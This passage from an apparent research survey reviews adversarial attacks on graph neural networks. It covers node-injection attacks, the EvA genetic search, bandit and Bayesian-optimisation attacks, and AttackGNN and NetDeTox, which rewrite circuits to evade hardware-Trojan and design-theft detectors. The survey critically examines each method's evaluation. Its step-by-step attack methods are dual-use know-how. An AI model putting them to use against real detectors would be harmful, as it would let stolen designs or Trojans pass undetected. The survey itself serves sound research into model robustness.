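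In the ablation on Cora and Citeseer, removing TIRBA's hint about the runner-up class weakened the attack more than removing the exchange of information or the new critic. This suggests a simpler reason for TIRBA's success, since an attacker could use such a hint without reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues included a crude version among their baselines, a node made of the most common words in the chosen class. Against the GCN on Cora, it succeeded in 41% of cases on average, compared with 76% for G2-SNIA. A similar baseline for TIRBA would show how much its agent adds to the hint.

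The injected features may also be less constrained than real ones. TIRBA's published formula leaves them as fractions between 0 and 1, and its training penalises their sum rather than the number above zero. A node could stay within that limit with small values for hundreds of words, which no real paper in Cora has. If the final attack doesn't round these values, the comparison with G2A2C, which adds whole words, is uneven.

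On PubMed, TIRBA raised the error rates from 23–28% to between 81% and 94%, but random nodes alone raised them to 61–64%, so most of the damage didn't require a trained agent. In the 2022 tests, a random node had no measurable effect on PubMed, even though the attacker could give it several links. PubMed's features are continuous, so TIRBA's random nodes may have had values far outside the usual range, which could explain the difference.

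### The same rival gives different results

The TIRBA paper cites TEANI but doesn't test against it, although both studies used a GCN, a GAT and an APPNP on the same three citation networks. Comparing their published numbers directly would be misleading because, before any attack, the APPNP in the TIRBA tests misclassified 31.4% of Cora's nodes, about twice as many as Zhao and Zhang's APPNP.

Both studies tested G2A2C, and its results show how much the set-up matters. On Cora, it raised the error rates of the GCN, GAT and APPNP by 17.9, 17.3 and 21.4 points in Zhao and Zhang's tests, but by only 13.3, 5.5 and 2.7 points in TIRBA's. Both papers report their own runs of competing methods, and a newer agent can look much better if the older one is poorly trained.

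TIRBA's results also raise doubts about whether queries are always better than gradients. PGD did more damage than G2A2C in 10 of the 16 comparisons. The paper notes that such gradient attacks can use either the victim or a surrogate, but doesn't specify which PGD used. If PGD used a surrogate, it beat a reinforcement learning agent that could query the victim. If it had full access to the victim, TIRBA beat an attacker with far more information.

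*Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested G2A2C in a setting that favours surrogates. Each surrogate had the victim's architecture, and the attacks aimed to lower accuracy across the whole test set. The best surrogate attack lowered accuracy more than G2A2C did in all 18 comparisons on undefended models, with results averaged over a GCN, a GAT and an APPNP. With 5% extra nodes on Cora, for example, accuracy was 89.8% under the best surrogate attack and 95.3% under G2A2C.

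Surrogates are therefore hard to beat when the architecture is known, but the comparison somewhat disadvantages G2A2C, which attacks one target at a time and can't easily spread a shared budget over many nodes. The query limit doesn't explain G2A2C's weakness, since QUGIA, Liu and colleagues' own query-based search, lowered accuracy to 81.5% with the same limit per node.

### What would count as architecture independence

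An attack would be fully independent of architecture if a policy trained on one victim also worked on another. The table shows how each study trained and tested its agent.

| Agent | Victims | Where the policy trained | Queries reported | Rivals that also queried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA2C (2022 tests) | GCN | On the victim | No | None of the surrogate attacks |
| G2-SNIA | GCN, SGCN, TAGCN, GCNII | On each victim | Enough detail to estimate | Neither gradient attack |
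| TEANI | GCN, GAT, APPNP | On each victim | No | G2A2C |
| TIRBA | GCN, SGC, APPNP, GAT | On each victim | No | G2A2C |

None of these studies reports using a policy on an architecture it wasn't trained on. The 2022 paper lists a more general agent as future work. G2-SNIA generalises more narrowly, with one agent handling many targets and every class. But Chen and colleagues drew its training targets from the same 1,000 nodes they used to test it, so even its performance on new nodes of the same graph is unknown.

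G2-SNIA queries the victim and the surrogate attacks it beat do not, which also makes it hard to credit its advantage to reinforcement learning. *Cluster Attack* (2021), an earlier query-based injection attack, points out the same difference between itself and its rival TDGIA, which makes no queries. An attacker with millions of queries could use them to improve a surrogate, for example by training several architectures and keeping the one whose attacks work best on the victim. If that attacker did as well as G2-SNIA with the same number of queries, the advantage would come from access to the victim rather than from reinforcement learning.

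## Which other searches need no gradients, and how do they compare?

An attacker who can query the victim can search directly for changes to the graph at hand, using the victim's outputs to choose the next attempt, instead of training an agent. An evolutionary attack keeps a pool of candidate edits and recombines the best. A bandit attack uses individual scores to estimate a direction of improvement, and Bayesian optimisation fits a small statistical model to the scores to reduce the number of queries. Some attacks need only predicted labels. Evolutionary search has the strongest results so far, since it has beaten a gradient attack that had full access to the victim.

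### How EvA evolves a list of edge flips

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, attack many nodes of a trained victim at once with a genetic algorithm. Each candidate attack is a list of edges to flip, and the budget sets its length. The algorithm usually starts with 1,024 random lists and repeats four steps 500 times:

1. Apply each list to the graph and measure the victim's accuracy on the nodes under attack. The lower the accuracy, the fitter the list.
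2. Keep the best lists, and choose parents for new ones by drawing two lists at random and taking the fitter.
3. Build each new list from stretches of two parents' lists (crossover).
4. Replace about 1% of the flips with new ones (mutation).

The search needs no derivative, so it can minimize accuracy itself instead of a differentiable loss. It also scores each list as a whole, so it accounts for interactions between edges. These interactions are common. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that every node they examined in Cora-ML had flips whose gradient had the wrong sign, and pairs of flips whose joint effect was the opposite of their separate effects.

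A small example shows one generation. Nodes A, B and C have features of 1, 1 and 5, and nodes D, E and F have features of −1, −1 and −5. The only edges are A–B and D–E. The victim averages each node's feature with its neighbours' features and uses the sign as the class, so it starts with every node right. The attacker can flip two edges and has four lists:

| List | Flips | Nodes now misclassified | Accuracy |
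|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add A–F, add A–D | A | 5/6 |
| 2 | Add B–C, add C–D | D | 5/6 |
| 3 | Delete A–B, delete D–E | None | 6/6 |
| 4 | Add A–E, add B–D | None | 6/6 |

Suppose one draw pairs list 1 with list 3 and the other pairs list 2 with list 4. Lists 1 and 2 win and become parents. A child that takes its first flip from list 1 and its second from list 2 adds A–F and C–D. The victim then misclassifies A and D, so accuracy falls to 4/6. The opposite child, with B–C and A–D, does no damage, and selection will soon remove it. Mutation can help too. If it replaces the useless A–D in a copy of list 1 with B–F, the victim misclassifies A and B.

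On a real graph, a random replacement edge would usually be far from any node under attack. EvA therefore requires at least one end of each new edge to be a node under attack that the victim still classifies correctly. In list 1, the victim already misclassifies A, so a new edge has to start from another node. The edge may still end at A, since a misclassified node can help to make the victim misclassify its neighbours.

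### Memory and large graphs

The lists take up little memory. The budget is a share of the edges that touch the attacked nodes, which are a tenth of the graph's nodes. On Cora-ML, a 5% budget is roughly 75 flips, so 1,024 lists hold about 77,000 numbers, while a gradient attack that scores every pair of nodes stores about 3.9 million. Scoring the lists takes more memory than storing them, because EvA joins many altered copies of the graph into one large graph to run the victim on them all at once. On large graphs, the attacker has to process fewer copies at a time.

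Large graphs also have far more possible lists of flips. EvA therefore divides the targets into groups and attacks the groups one after another, each time starting from the graph as altered so far. A search for four flips among 1,000 node pairs has about $1{,}000^4$ possible ordered lists, while two searches for two flips each have a combined total of only $2 \times 1{,}000^2$. But the attacker can miss combinations of flips that would have worked across groups.

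Dividing the targets was clearly worthwhile on the large OGB-arXiv network. With a 5% budget, EvA lowered a GCN's accuracy from 70.5% to 65.2% without division, and to 51.6% with the targets divided into 98 groups of 500 nodes. Division also strengthened PR-BCD, the gradient attack that works on random blocks of pairs, although EvA remained the stronger attack. With a 1% budget and no division, PR-BCD was slightly better, lowering accuracy to 66.3% compared with 66.9% for EvA. Dividing the targets did not help on the much smaller Cora-ML network.

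### EvA against a gradient attack with full access

In the main tests, the victims trained without seeing the test nodes and were attacked after training. The next table gives the accuracy that Akhondzadeh and colleagues report on Cora-ML under PR-BCD and under EvA. GPRGNN is a model related to APPNP that learns how much weight to give information from each distance.

| Victim | 1% budget | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
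|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 76.4 / 74.8 | 73.2 / 69.0 | 66.5 / 53.0 | 58.5 / 42.0 | 47.2 / 35.4 |
| GAT | 70.1 / 64.2 | 66.6 / 58.5 | 58.6 / 41.0 | 49.6 / 15.3 | 36.9 / 8.1 |
| APPNP | 78.7 / 76.7 | 75.3 / 71.0 | 68.8 / 56.5 | 61.6 / 49.3 | 50.0 / 41.4 |
| GPRGNN | 75.0 / 72.5 | 71.7 / 66.8 | 64.8 / 51.5 | 57.9 / 42.2 | 48.7 / 34.5 |

EvA lowered accuracy more than PR-BCD in all 72 comparisons across three networks, four victims and six budgets. The extra drop averaged 10.4 points in these comparisons, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues report an average of about 11 points across their experiments. EvA's lead depends strongly on the budget. The next table shows this lead in points, averaged over the four victims.

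| Network | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 3.0 | 5.3 | 14.2 | 19.7 | 18.1 | 15.8 |
| PubMed | 2.2 | 3.4 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| Citeseer | 1.3 | 3.2 | 8.4 | 15.5 | 20.1 | 23.2 |

PR-BCD had access to the victim's exact gradients and EvA only to its predictions, so EvA's advantage must come from its search, including the freedom to minimize accuracy directly. More computation may explain part of the advantage, since EvA evaluates about 512,000 altered graphs and PR-BCD takes 600 gradient steps. But when Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave PR-BCD more steps and blocks of up to four million pairs on PubMed, it barely improved, while EvA kept improving with larger populations and more rounds.

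With the 5% budget on Cora-ML, EvA made the GCN misclassify about 79 more of the 281 test nodes than it did without an attack, or roughly one per flipped edge. PR-BCD added about 41. EvA also spread its edits more widely, using more of the budget on well-connected nodes and on nodes that the victim classified with a large margin.

The lead was largest on the GAT, at 15.7 points on average, compared with 9.7 on the GCN, 8.7 on GPRGNN and 7.3 on APPNP. A GAT recalculates its attention weights when an edge is added, so the slope at zero may be especially poor at predicting the effect of the whole edge, though no experiment tests this explanation.

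Other set-ups were less favourable to EvA:

- When a GCN had trained on the whole of Cora-ML, as in most earlier studies, EvA's lead peaked at 6.2 points with a 5% budget. PR-BCD was 1.3 points ahead at 20%.
- On a network of computer products from Amazon, the lead shrank from 4.3 points at a 1% budget to 1.9 at 10%.
- With a rule that no node's link count could grow by more than half, EvA beat LRBCD, the version of PR-BCD built for that rule, on Cora-ML and Citeseer. On PubMed, LRBCD won against the GCN at budgets of 10% and above, by 6.5 points at 20%.

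The study also includes one surrogate-based attack, PGA, which used a GCN's gradients against both a GCN and GPRGNN. With a 10% budget on Cora-ML, PGA lowered accuracy to 64.6% on the GCN and 61.6% on GPRGNN, while EvA lowered it to about 42% on each. The change of architecture did not visibly weaken PGA, so this gap mostly reflects EvA's direct queries and better search.

Accuracy can't guide the search when the attack targets a single node, because it is either 0 or 1 and every failed list of flips scores the same. EvA instead uses the margin between the victim's class scores, so the attacker needs to see those scores and not just labels. PR-BCD was better when only one flip was allowed, and EvA was better with two or more. With up to ten flips per node on Cora-ML, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two.

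### Why the genetic attack of 2018 fell behind

Dai and colleagues had already included a genetic algorithm in their 2018 paper, which they ran with 100 candidates for 10 rounds. Its crossover kept the edges that the parents shared and a random selection of the rest, and its mutation moved one end of an altered edge. It used the victim's loss to measure each candidate's fitness, so it needed the victim's confidence scores.

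Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute its weak results in their tests to the loss and the mutation. They rebuilt it in their own framework and changed one part at a time. The figures are a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML.

| Version | 2% budget | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 80.3% | 78.9% | 76.9% | 75.1% |
| With EvA's mutation | 76.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% | 65.3% |
| With accuracy as the fitness | 69.4% | 54.0% | 48.3% | 44.4% |
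| Both changes (EvA) | 69.0% | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.7% |

Changing the fitness from cross-entropy to accuracy produced most of the improvement and was enough on its own to beat PR-BCD. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding further damage to nodes that the victim already misclassifies, the same flaw that GraD corrects in gradient attacks. With accuracy as the fitness, EvA's mutation added only one point at a 5% budget but more than six at 10%. The original 2018 method trails EvA by a wide margin, but the exact gap is uncertain because another comparison in the paper gives the second row's figures as that method's results.

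The 2018 attack did work in its original tests, which attacked one graph or one node at a time, so a poor loss could not waste the budget on other targets. When the task was counting a graph's connected components, it did more damage than both RL-S2V and the gradient attack in all 12 settings, although RL-S2V saw only labels. The method fell behind when one budget had to cover hundreds of nodes.

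### Attacking certificates and prediction sets

EvA needs only a score for each candidate, so the attacker can replace accuracy with another measure. One choice is the share of nodes with a robustness certificate, a guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter the node's prediction. Computing these certificates requires majority votes over many randomly altered copies of the graph, and the votes have no useful gradient. EvA saves time by reusing the random copies and redrawing only the edges that a candidate flips.

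On Cora-ML, Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked a certificate that covers up to three deleted edges. With a 5% budget, the share of nodes both correctly classified and certified fell below the accuracy of a model that ignores edges. The classifier's ordinary accuracy stayed about the same, so an owner who checked only accuracy would not notice the attack. The certificates remained valid because they apply to the graph the model receives, which the attacker had already altered.

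EvA can also attack conformal prediction, which gives each node a set of possible classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The defender uses calibration nodes with known labels to set a probability cut-off for including a class. If the model gives the true class a probability above 0.2 for 90% of those nodes, the defender includes every class above 0.2. The guarantee holds as long as the calibration nodes and the test nodes are interchangeable. An attacker who rewires the test nodes can push the probabilities of many of their true classes below 0.2 without the cut-off falling to match.

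The attacker doesn't know which nodes the defender will calibrate on, so EvA uses all the unlabelled nodes as an estimate. In tests, the share of sets containing the true class fell quickly as the budget grew, but more slowly when the GCN was adversarially trained. A second version of the attack, which makes the sets larger and therefore less informative, worked on both ordinary and adversarially trained GCNs.

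### Estimating a direction from single scores

In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses an option and learns only that option's payoff. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* treats each set of links to flip at a target node as an option. The payoff comes from the victim's margin $L$, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class. The attacker wants to lower $L$.

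The attacker gives each of the $N$ possible links a strength between 0 and 1. In each round, the attacker nudges the strengths by a small amount $\delta$ in a random direction $u$, flips the links with the highest strengths, and queries the victim once. The estimated gradient is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{N}{\delta}\, L(s + \delta u)\, u.$$

The attacker then moves the strengths against this estimate and brings them back within the budget.

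An example with a single link shows how one score can give the right slope on average. Let $L(s) = 0.8 - 0.2s$, which has a slope of −0.2. At $s = 0.5$ with $\delta = 0.1$, nudging $s$ up gives a score of 0.68 and a slope estimate of 6.8, while nudging it down gives a score of 0.72 and an estimate of −7.2. These estimates average to the true slope of −0.2, but each is about 35 times too large in magnitude, and half of them have the wrong sign.

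Rounding makes this worse because each link in the victim's input must be either present or absent. A small change in any direction usually rounds to the same set of flipped links and returns the same score, so the score doesn't help the attacker choose a direction.

The published settings raise a further doubt. In the node tests, $\delta$ was one millionth and the step size was one ten-thousandth. If the code applies these settings without rescaling, each update on Cora would be about 270,000 times as long as the margin, while no strength can exceed 1. Cutting the result back to the budget would then keep only the links where the latest random direction was most extreme, and almost nothing from earlier rounds. The attack would be close to trying new random sets of links at the target until one works.

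With 50 queries per target, it still fooled more than 80% of the targeted nodes in the citation networks at the larger budgets, while RL-S2V fooled at most 80%. Against a GIN that classified images converted into graphs, it succeeded in about 60% of cases, compared with less than 53% for RL-S2V. The random baseline did worse, but it flipped links between random pairs of nodes, apparently without requiring that they include the target. A fairer control would flip random links at the target, with the same 50 tries.

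### What the bandit attack's guarantee covers

The paper also offers a theorem about regret, the total gap between the attacker's results over $T$ queries and those of the best possible set of links $s^*$:

$$\text{Reg}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(s^t)\right] - T\,L(s^*) = O\big(\sqrt{N}\,T^{3/4}\big).$$

Dividing by $T$ gives an average gap of order $\sqrt{N}/T^{1/4}$, which approaches zero as the number of queries grows. If the theorem held, the attacker's average choice would eventually be nearly as good as the best one.

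This bound guarantees very little about an attack with 50 queries. On Cora, $\sqrt{N}/T^{1/4}$ is about 20 for such an attack, although the margin can never exceed 1. Ignoring the unknown constant, the expression falls to 1 only after $N^2$ queries, or about 7.3 million. The bound also applies to the average over all rounds, while the attack returns the last set of links it tried. Even an attack close to the best possible one can fail, because some nodes may withstand every attack within the budget.

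The theorem assumes a convex loss, for which moving downhill can't end in a poor local minimum. The paper notes that a GNN's loss often isn't convex and leaves that case to future work.

The proof has a more basic problem. One term in it bounds the harm done by rounding strengths to whole links, and is proportional to

$$T\,N^{3/4}\sqrt{1 + \eta/\delta},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With any positive step, the square root is at least 1, so this term grows in proportion to $T$ and the bound on the average gap never shrinks. The proof avoids this by setting $\eta = \delta\left(\frac{R}{N\sqrt{T}} - 1\right)$, where $R$ is the radius of a ball that contains all the allowed strengths. Since $R$ need not exceed $\sqrt{N}$, this makes $\eta$ negative, and the attacker would move the strengths in the wrong direction. The experiments used positive steps, so the published proof doesn't cover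 the attack that was tested.

### Choosing each query with Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation suits problems in which each trial is expensive. It fits a model to the trials made so far, and uses the model's predictions and its uncertainty to choose the next trial. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* applies it to victims that classify whole graphs, in an attack called GRABNEL. The attacker sees the victim's probabilities for all the classes and tries to raise

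$$\max_{t \ne y} \log f(G')_t - \log f(G')_y,$$

where $y$ is the class that the victim gave to the original graph and $f(G')_t$ is its probability for class $t$ on the altered graph. The attack succeeds when this number rises above zero.

GRABNEL's model only has to predict how well an edit to one particular graph will work, which is easier to learn from a few queries than imitating the victim, as a gray-box surrogate does. It uses the Weisfeiler–Lehman procedure to describe each altered graph by counting patterns in the nodes' neighbourhoods. In the four-node row from earlier, if we ignore the features, the first round finds two nodes with one neighbour and two nodes with two. After the attacker joins the ends, it finds four nodes with two neighbours. Further rounds take in the neighbours' own patterns.

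A Bayesian linear regression then relates the counts to the attack's score. It starts by assuming that most patterns don't matter, which helps when there are thousands of patterns and only a few dozen queries. The regression predicts a score for each candidate edit, with a margin of error, and an acquisition function combines the two. Suppose the predictions for two edits are −0.2 ± 0.1 and −0.5 ± 0.6. A common rule adds the margin of error to the prediction, which gives −0.1 and 0.1, so the attacker tries the second edit, which has a lower predicted score but a better chance of success.

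GRABNEL uses a version of the 2018 genetic algorithm to search for the edit with the best acquisition value. This takes thousands of evaluations, but they require no victim queries because they run on the regression. Each new candidate shares one end with an edge that has already worked well.

GRABNEL keeps the search manageable by dividing its queries into stages and choosing one edge flip per stage. With 100 queries and a limit of five flips, for example, it would use up to 20 queries to test candidates for the first flip, keep the best one, and continue only if the attack had not yet succeeded. This tends to produce small attacks. Like Metattack, GRABNEL is greedy and could miss flips that work only together, although a later stage can reverse an earlier flip. The same procedure can rewire edges or inject nodes.

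### Attacks that see only a label

EvA can attack many nodes using only their predicted labels, because accuracy over hundreds of nodes changes in small steps. But a single graph has only one label, which usually stays the same until the attack succeeds. An attacker can still get a graded signal by measuring how far a set of edits must go before the label changes.

*Hard Label Black Box Node Injection Attack on Graph Neural Network* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2022) adapts an edge attack that Mu and colleagues published in 2021. The attacker gives each possible edge a strength, scales all the strengths up together, and flips an edge when its scaled strength reaches 0.5. A binary search finds the smallest scale at which the label changes.

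Suppose the label changes only if the attacker adds two particular edges. With strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, the label changes when the second edge appears, at a scale of $0.5/0.6 = 0.83$. With strengths of 0.71 and 0.71, it changes at 0.71. The second set of strengths is better because it changes the label at a smaller scale, and the attacker can learn this from labels alone. By repeating such comparisons, the attacker can estimate a gradient for the strengths. The final objective also penalises strengths above 0.5 to reduce the number of flipped edges.

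Zhou and colleagues inject new nodes into the graph and change only those nodes' edges. They choose the new nodes' features at the start to resemble the rest of the graph. The victims were GINs trained on COIL-DEL (objects in images, 100 classes), IMDB-BINARY (film actors) and NCI1 (molecules). The table shows the results when the attacker first linked the new nodes to the best-connected node in the graph.

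| Dataset | Success, 10% new nodes | Success, 15% new nodes | Average edges flipped | Average edges in original graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-DEL | 50% | 64% | 14 / 12 | 97 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 28% | 54% | 167 / 104 | 54 |
| NCI1 | 47% | 63% | 128 / 165 | 32 |

On the two datasets with two classes, the attack flipped more edges than the average graph contained. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the boundary between two classes can be much farther away than the boundary with the nearest of 99 other classes.

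With 10% new nodes on IMDB-BINARY, 14 of the 21 successful attacks needed no search because attaching the nodes was enough to change the label. The study compared different ways of attaching nodes and choosing features but did not compare its attack with others. In another test, on COIL-DEL, the attack averaged between 544 and 823 queries per graph.

### How the searches compare

The table compares these methods with reinforcement learning. A query to EvA's victim returns predictions for all the nodes under attack, while each query in the bandit attack is about one target.

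| Search | Feedback needed | Queries | Reuse on new graphs | Guarantee | Largest graph tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Labels for RL-S2V; scores for many others | Many in training (about 6.6 million for G2-SNIA) | Yes for RL-S2V, without new queries | None | 2.4 million nodes |
| Genetic algorithm of 2018 | Scores | About 1,000 per target | No, starts again | None | 2.4 million nodes |
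| EvA | Labels for many nodes; scores for one | About 512,000 per attack | No, starts again | None | 169,343 nodes |
| Bandit attack | Scores | 50 per target | No, starts again | Regret bound, with a flawed proof | 19,717 nodes |
| Bayesian optimisation (GRABNEL) | Scores | Limit set in advance; far fewer than RL-S2V | No, starts again | None | Designed for graphs of 1,000 nodes or more |
| Label-only node injection | Labels | 544–823 per graph | No, starts again | None | Datasets averaging 20–30 nodes |

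The sizes in the last column make the first two methods look better than they are. On the network of 2.4 million nodes, the attacker only had to delete one edge near the target, while EvA had to choose among all the node pairs involving tens of thousands of targets.

EvA's half a million queries come to about 1,800 for each test node on Cora-ML, compared with 50 for the bandit attack. A developer testing a model on their own computer can easily run that many, and the PubMed tests took minutes. An outsider would have to submit half a million altered versions of the whole graph, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge can be unrealistic. Bayesian optimisation suits an outsider better, provided the victim model returns its scores. Reinforcement learning may be worth the training it requires when there are many similar targets.

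Few of these methods have been compared directly. RL-S2V is the most common point of comparison, having been tested against the genetic algorithm, the bandit attack and GRABNEL. But these tests used different victims and datasets, and the bandit study replaced RL-S2V's reward with its own loss. It also counts the training of RL-S2V's network separately, so its query comparison may omit most of the queries RL-S2V used. Results against RL-S2V are therefore not a reliable basis for ranking the bandit attack against GRABNEL.

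The EvA study compares its attack with gradient attacks and the older genetic algorithm, but not with reinforcement learning, the bandit attack or Bayesian optimisation. Neither the EvA study nor the bandit study tests whether the edits its attack finds on one architecture also harm another. A useful comparison would test every method, including random edits near the target, with the same victims, feedback and number of queries.

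## What changes when every edit must keep a circuit or program working?

The attacks described so far could flip any edge within the budget, because a citation network remains valid with one more link. Adding a wire to a circuit, however, may make it compute the wrong answer. The attacker has to choose among whole edits that preserve the circuit's function, and the gradient for a single edge is a poor guide to that choice. Even a perfect copy of the victim would not solve this problem, because a step between the edit and the result has no derivative.

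Chip companies often buy parts of their designs from other firms and have the chips made abroad. Researchers have therefore built GNNs to detect stolen designs and hardware Trojans, which are malicious additions to a circuit. These models' graphs usually have logic gates as nodes and wires as edges.

### One added wire in a full adder

*AttackGNN* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a full adder, a small circuit that adds three bits. It takes A, B and the carry from the previous column, and outputs a sum bit and a new carry. Adding one edge to the adder's graph changes what the circuit computes. It also connects two sources to the same gate input, which breaks the design rules.

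Adding a single edge can break a circuit. In a standard full adder, the carry-out is 1 if A and B are both 1, or if exactly one of them is 1 and the carry-in is 1. Suppose the edge with the largest gradient runs from the carry-in to the gate that computes A AND B. If that gate has a spare input, adding the edge makes it output 1 only when all three bits are 1. The adder is still correct for seven of its eight possible inputs, but when A and B are 1 and the carry-in is 0, both outputs are 0, so the circuit computes 1 + 1 = 0. If the gate has no spare input, the new wire has to share one with A or B, and the two signals conflict whenever they differ.

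Edits that preserve the function usually change several things at once. For example, De Morgan's law allows "A and B" to be replaced with "not (not A or not B)". This turns one gate into four and three wires into six, and the circuit works only when all the changes are in place. A structural gradient scores each wire separately, so the sum of the scores would not reliably predict the effect of the whole replacement.

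### From features back to a working object

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes the inverse feature-mapping problem, the task of turning altered features back into a real object. It also lists four constraints that anyone attacking real objects should state in advance: which changes the attacker can make, what behaviour must stay the same, whether the result would look plausible to a person, and whether it would survive ordinary processing such as the removal of unused code.

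No procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave the same, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence by a set of tests. Circuits without memory are easier to compare because they have a finite number of possible inputs, and software can prove that two of them match, although the proof may take a long time. An attacker can also avoid most of the checking by using only edits known to preserve the function.

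Reinforcement learning suits this constraint because it can treat each function-preserving edit as an action. In *Semantics-preserving Reinforcement Learning Attack Against Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), such an attack evaded GNN malware classifiers significantly more often than four simpler attacks, including a gradient-based one. The same constraint applies to poisoning. *GRAFT* (Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao, 2026) rejects random and gradient-guided changes to training circuits because neither guarantees that the circuits still work.

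### AttackGNN's actions and rewards

AttackGNN rewrites circuits using a synthesis tool, the software engineers use to turn a circuit description into gates. Such a tool can build the same function in many ways. Ten of the agent's eleven actions restrict the types of gate the tool may use when it rebuilds the circuit, and the other does nothing. The agent never edits the wiring directly, so every circuit it produces should compute the same function as the original.

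An earlier version of the agent used smaller transformations built into one synthesis tool. In tests on GNN4IP, a detector of copied designs, it failed on most of the circuits it attacked because the transformations often barely changed the structure. The new actions make larger changes and work with any common synthesis tool.

Edits that keep a circuit or program working can be much larger than the edits in earlier sections. An attack on Cora might alter 5% of the edges, while AttackGNN has no edge budget and can rebuild the entire graph, so its success rates can't be compared with those of attacks that flip a few edges.

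The agent's input is 13 numbers describing the circuit, such as the counts of inputs, wires and gates of each type. Two different circuits can have the same counts and respond differently to the same action. This technically breaks the MDP's requirement that the current state determine what can happen next, but the counts may still contain enough information for the agent to learn something useful.

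Each query to GNN4IP takes at least a few seconds, and rebuilding a large circuit can take minutes, so Gohil and colleagues query the victim only at the end of each episode. Against GNN4IP, this raised training speed from 18 to 68 steps per minute, and the share of successful episodes rose from 77% to 89%.

Such sparse rewards are less of a problem here than in the earlier attacks, because episodes have at most five steps and most succeed.

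### One agent for several victims

Gohil and colleagues wanted one agent to attack several tools, so they used a contextual MDP. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines this as a set of MDPs that share their states and actions but can differ in their rewards and in the effects of actions. A context determines which MDP applies. In the paper's main example, a website serves customers of different types and has to infer each customer's type from the pages they visit.

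AttackGNN's version is simpler because the agent knows the context. A four-digit code identifies the tool under attack, and each tool has its own reward:

- **GNN4IP** compares two circuits and gives a similarity score from −1 to 1. The reward is 1 if it fails to recognise a copy and 0 otherwise.
- **TrojanSAINT** labels each gate as clean or part of a Trojan. The reward is 1 minus the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of gate.
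- **GNN-RE** identifies the function of each gate, for example as part of an adder or a multiplier, which helps with reverse engineering. The reward is 1 minus its accuracy.
- **OMLA** predicts the secret key that unlocks a deliberately obscured circuit. The reward is $e^{-5|0.5-p|}$, where $p$ is the share of key bits it predicts correctly.

The reward for fooling OMLA is highest when $p$, the share of key bits it gets right, is 50%, because if it got every bit wrong, flipping them all would reveal the key. The reward is about 0.11 when $p$ is 95%, 0.61 when it is 60%, and 1 when it is 50%. Fooling OMLA protects the circuit's owner, since OMLA is a tool for breaking the circuit's protection.

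The four tools use three kinds of GNN, but this is weak evidence that the attack doesn't depend on architecture, because the agent trains on every tool it attacks and the tools also differ in their tasks and data. Hallak and colleagues point out that when the contexts are known and few, one can learn a separate model for each. Gohil and colleagues argue that a shared agent saves time by reusing knowledge, but they don't compare it with four separate agents.

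### What the 100% success rate covers

Gohil and colleagues describe their targets as five tools and report 100% success against all of them. They attacked only four.

| Tool | Type of GNN | Test set | Definition of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN4IP | GCN with attention | 31 circuits | Similarity below 0 for a copy |
| TrojanSAINT | GAT | 16 circuits with Trojans | Average accuracy on the two kinds of gate below 50% |
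| GNN-RE | GAT | 24 arithmetic circuits | Accuracy of 25% or less |
| OMLA | GIN | 4 sets, with 3,996 locked circuits in total | 50–55% of key bits correct |
| GNN4TJ | GCN with attention | 15 clean circuits and 19 with Trojans | Not attacked |

GNN4TJ, which detects Trojans in whole circuits, classified all 34 circuits as infected. This is a serious failure of the detector, but not a successful attack. Attacking it would have been pointless, because it would probably have classified any altered circuit as infected too.

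For the other four tools, 100% means that the agent found at least one successful version of every circuit or set in the test, even if other attempts failed. The agent found these versions while training on the same circuits, so the figure measures how well it searches, not how well it would do on new circuits.

The search was very small against TrojanSAINT and GNN-RE because each episode had one step, in which the agent chose one of 11 actions. An attacker could have tried the ten actions that change a circuit on all 40 circuits with 400 evaluations and no learning. Reinforcement learning could be more useful against GNN4IP and OMLA, where five steps allow about 161,000 sequences, but even there the paper doesn't compare it with random choices.

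Gohil and colleagues also inserted a Trojan into an encryption circuit and found ten versions on which TrojanSAINT scored 50% or less. When the agent again took one step, every action that actually changed the circuit succeeded. In this case, then, the detector was unreliable on almost any rebuilt version of the circuit. An owner could discover this without an attacker's help.

GNN4IP also misclassified unrelated designs as copies. The agent rebuilt two unrelated processors, and within an hour of training it had more than 100 versions of each that GNN4IP classified as copies of the other. A company that relied on the tool could miss a theft or accuse an innocent competitor.

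### NetDeTox adds a language model

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *NetDeTox*, tried to reduce a cost that AttackGNN ignores. A rebuilt circuit may take up much more silicon, which makes the chip more expensive. NetDeTox rewrites small regions instead of the whole circuit and divides the work in three:

1. A reinforcement learning agent groups similar gates and learns which groups are worth changing. Its reward rises when the victim's performance falls and drops when the circuit's area grows.
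2. A language model picks gates from the agent's shortlist, decides how large a region around them to rewrite, and chooses one of 20 permitted sets of gate types.
3. A synthesis tool rewrites the region. NetDeTox rejects the result if it has errors or computes a different function, and the language model then revises its plan.

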